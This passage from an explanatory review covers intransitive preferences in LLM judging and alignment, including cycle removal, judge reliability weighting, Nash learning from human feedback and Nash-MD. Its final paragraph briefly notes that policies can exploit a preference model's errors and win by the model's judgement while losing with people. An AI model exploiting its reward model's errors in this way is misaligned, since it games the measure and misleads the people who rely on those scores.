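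The training made the cleaned judges much more consistent but only slightly closer to human judgments. Agreement with human verdicts rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, and the correlation with human rankings rose from 0.96 to 0.97.

Both methods assume that there is a true order to recover. Hu and colleagues prove that, with enough judges, PGED very probably recovers every preference in a true order without cycles, provided that each judge's errors are independent and each judge is more likely to report a true preference than to reverse it. A true order is plausible for programming and mathematics, where an answer passes the tests or fails them, but much less plausible for stories. Because the proof assumes a true order, it can't show whether one exists.

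If there is no such order, deleting cycles can delete real disagreement. Among the disagreeing raters, the weakest link is C's win over A. Deleting it gives the order A, B, C but hides that 55% of raters prefer C to A. For the dice filters, all three links are equally strong, so the method returns a clear order that depends only on how it breaks ties.

Cleaning the judge's training data could do more lasting harm, because the judge may learn a consistent order that few readers share. Yu and colleagues note that people agree on only 65.7% of such comparisons and that open-ended tasks lack an order everyone accepts. They take this as a reason to remove ambiguous verdicts, but it could equally be a reason to keep them and train the judge to predict how people's verdicts split.

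Another option is to keep every verdict but give some judges less weight. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a reliability value for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates these values together with the ranking, without human labels. Judges with more consistent verdicts received higher reliability values, and the resulting rankings were better than those from simple averaging. But the method assumes a single ranking for all judges, so it would probably discount a judge who consistently held a different view.

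Removing cycles seems to help when most of them come from mistakes. A team can check this by repeating the comparisons before deleting anything, since a cycle caused by mistakes will usually disappear. If the cycle returns, a team that needs a single ranking can still remove the cycles to produce one, as long as it also reports the original win rates.

### Training towards the unbeaten mixture

Some researchers accept that preferences may be cyclic and train a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits Bradley-Terry scores to pairwise verdicts, then trains a policy to write high-scoring outputs. Munos and colleagues replaced the scores with a model that can represent a cycle because it takes two outputs and predicts how often people prefer the first.

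Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy π whose lowest win rate against any rival π′ is as high as possible:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of W(π, π′).

This is the von Neumann winner when the candidates include every possible policy. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes its main guarantee, a win rate of one half against any other policy that gives one output per prompt.

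Adding candidates can change which policy is unbeaten. In the nine-output example, the equal mixture is unbeaten among the three filters, but a policy that always writes output 9 beats it. When any policy can be a candidate and there is one consistent rater, the equilibrium is to always write the best output. A random mixture is needed only if the preferences between individual outputs form a cycle, for example because raters disagree.

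Munos and colleagues give an example with three outputs and three groups of people. Each group has a preference between only one pair of outputs, and the groups' combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of people, RLHF trains the policy to write the first output every time. If the shares change to 35%, 32.5% and 32.5%, RLHF trains it to write the second output every time. The equilibrium gives each output close to a third of the probability in both cases, so it is less sensitive to small changes in who the raters are, but users get an output chosen partly at random.

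In practice, they also penalise both policies for moving away from a trusted starting policy μ. The objective becomes

W(π, π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, there is exactly one equilibrium.

Finding it isn't as simple as training a policy to beat its current version. In a cycle, that can send the policy from A to C to B and back again. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent partway between the current policy and the starting one. Each step changes the probability of an output y according to

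new probability of y ∝ (opponent's probability of y) · exp(η · W(y, opponent)),

where η sets the size of the step. Outputs that often beat the opponent become more likely. In the idealised version, the divergence from the equilibrium falls at least in proportion to one over the number of steps.

The experiments with summaries also show why a weak baseline can mislead. The RLHF policy beat the starting policy 99.0% of the time and the best Nash-MD policy beat it 98.2% of the time, yet Nash-MD beat RLHF in 59.8% of direct comparisons. Another policy, trained only to beat the starting policy, did so 94.3% of the time but won 14.8% of its comparisons with RLHF. An LLM judged these comparisons, and Munos and colleagues caution that the results don't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods learned from different models of preference.

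Researchers have since mostly tried to make the method practical. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one version, Direct Nash Optimization, and tested it on two small chatbots. Three rounds of training raised their win rates against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, from 31.7% to 45.3% and from 6.8% to 18.4%. Each result came from a single run, and GPT-4o supplied example answers, rated the training data and judged the final comparison.

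These gains are weak evidence that the method handles cycles. The practical version has a judge rate each answer, then trains the chatbot on pairs of answers whose ratings are far apart. Ratings of answers to one prompt can't form a cycle, so the training pairs for that prompt can't contain one. Tsai and colleagues say that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical version. Leaving out GPT-4o's example answers was among the changes that lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning from a stronger model.

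Other successors from 2025 and 2026 keep the equilibrium but change how to reach it, some by using faster updates. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) moves the search to when the model produces its answer, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same objective to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that the objective of preparing for the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic for a text generator. It proposes instead starting from one output and repeatedly moving to alternatives that people tend to prefer. The objection is somewhat persuasive for filtered policies, since a team usually has a few known candidates and no adversary searching for a policy to beat them.

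A more basic problem is that the guarantee holds only for the preferences the preference model has learned. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) warns that even when a preference model allows cycles, policies can exploit its errors. A policy that is unbeaten according to the model could therefore still lose when people judge its outputs, so the team would need human comparisons to check.
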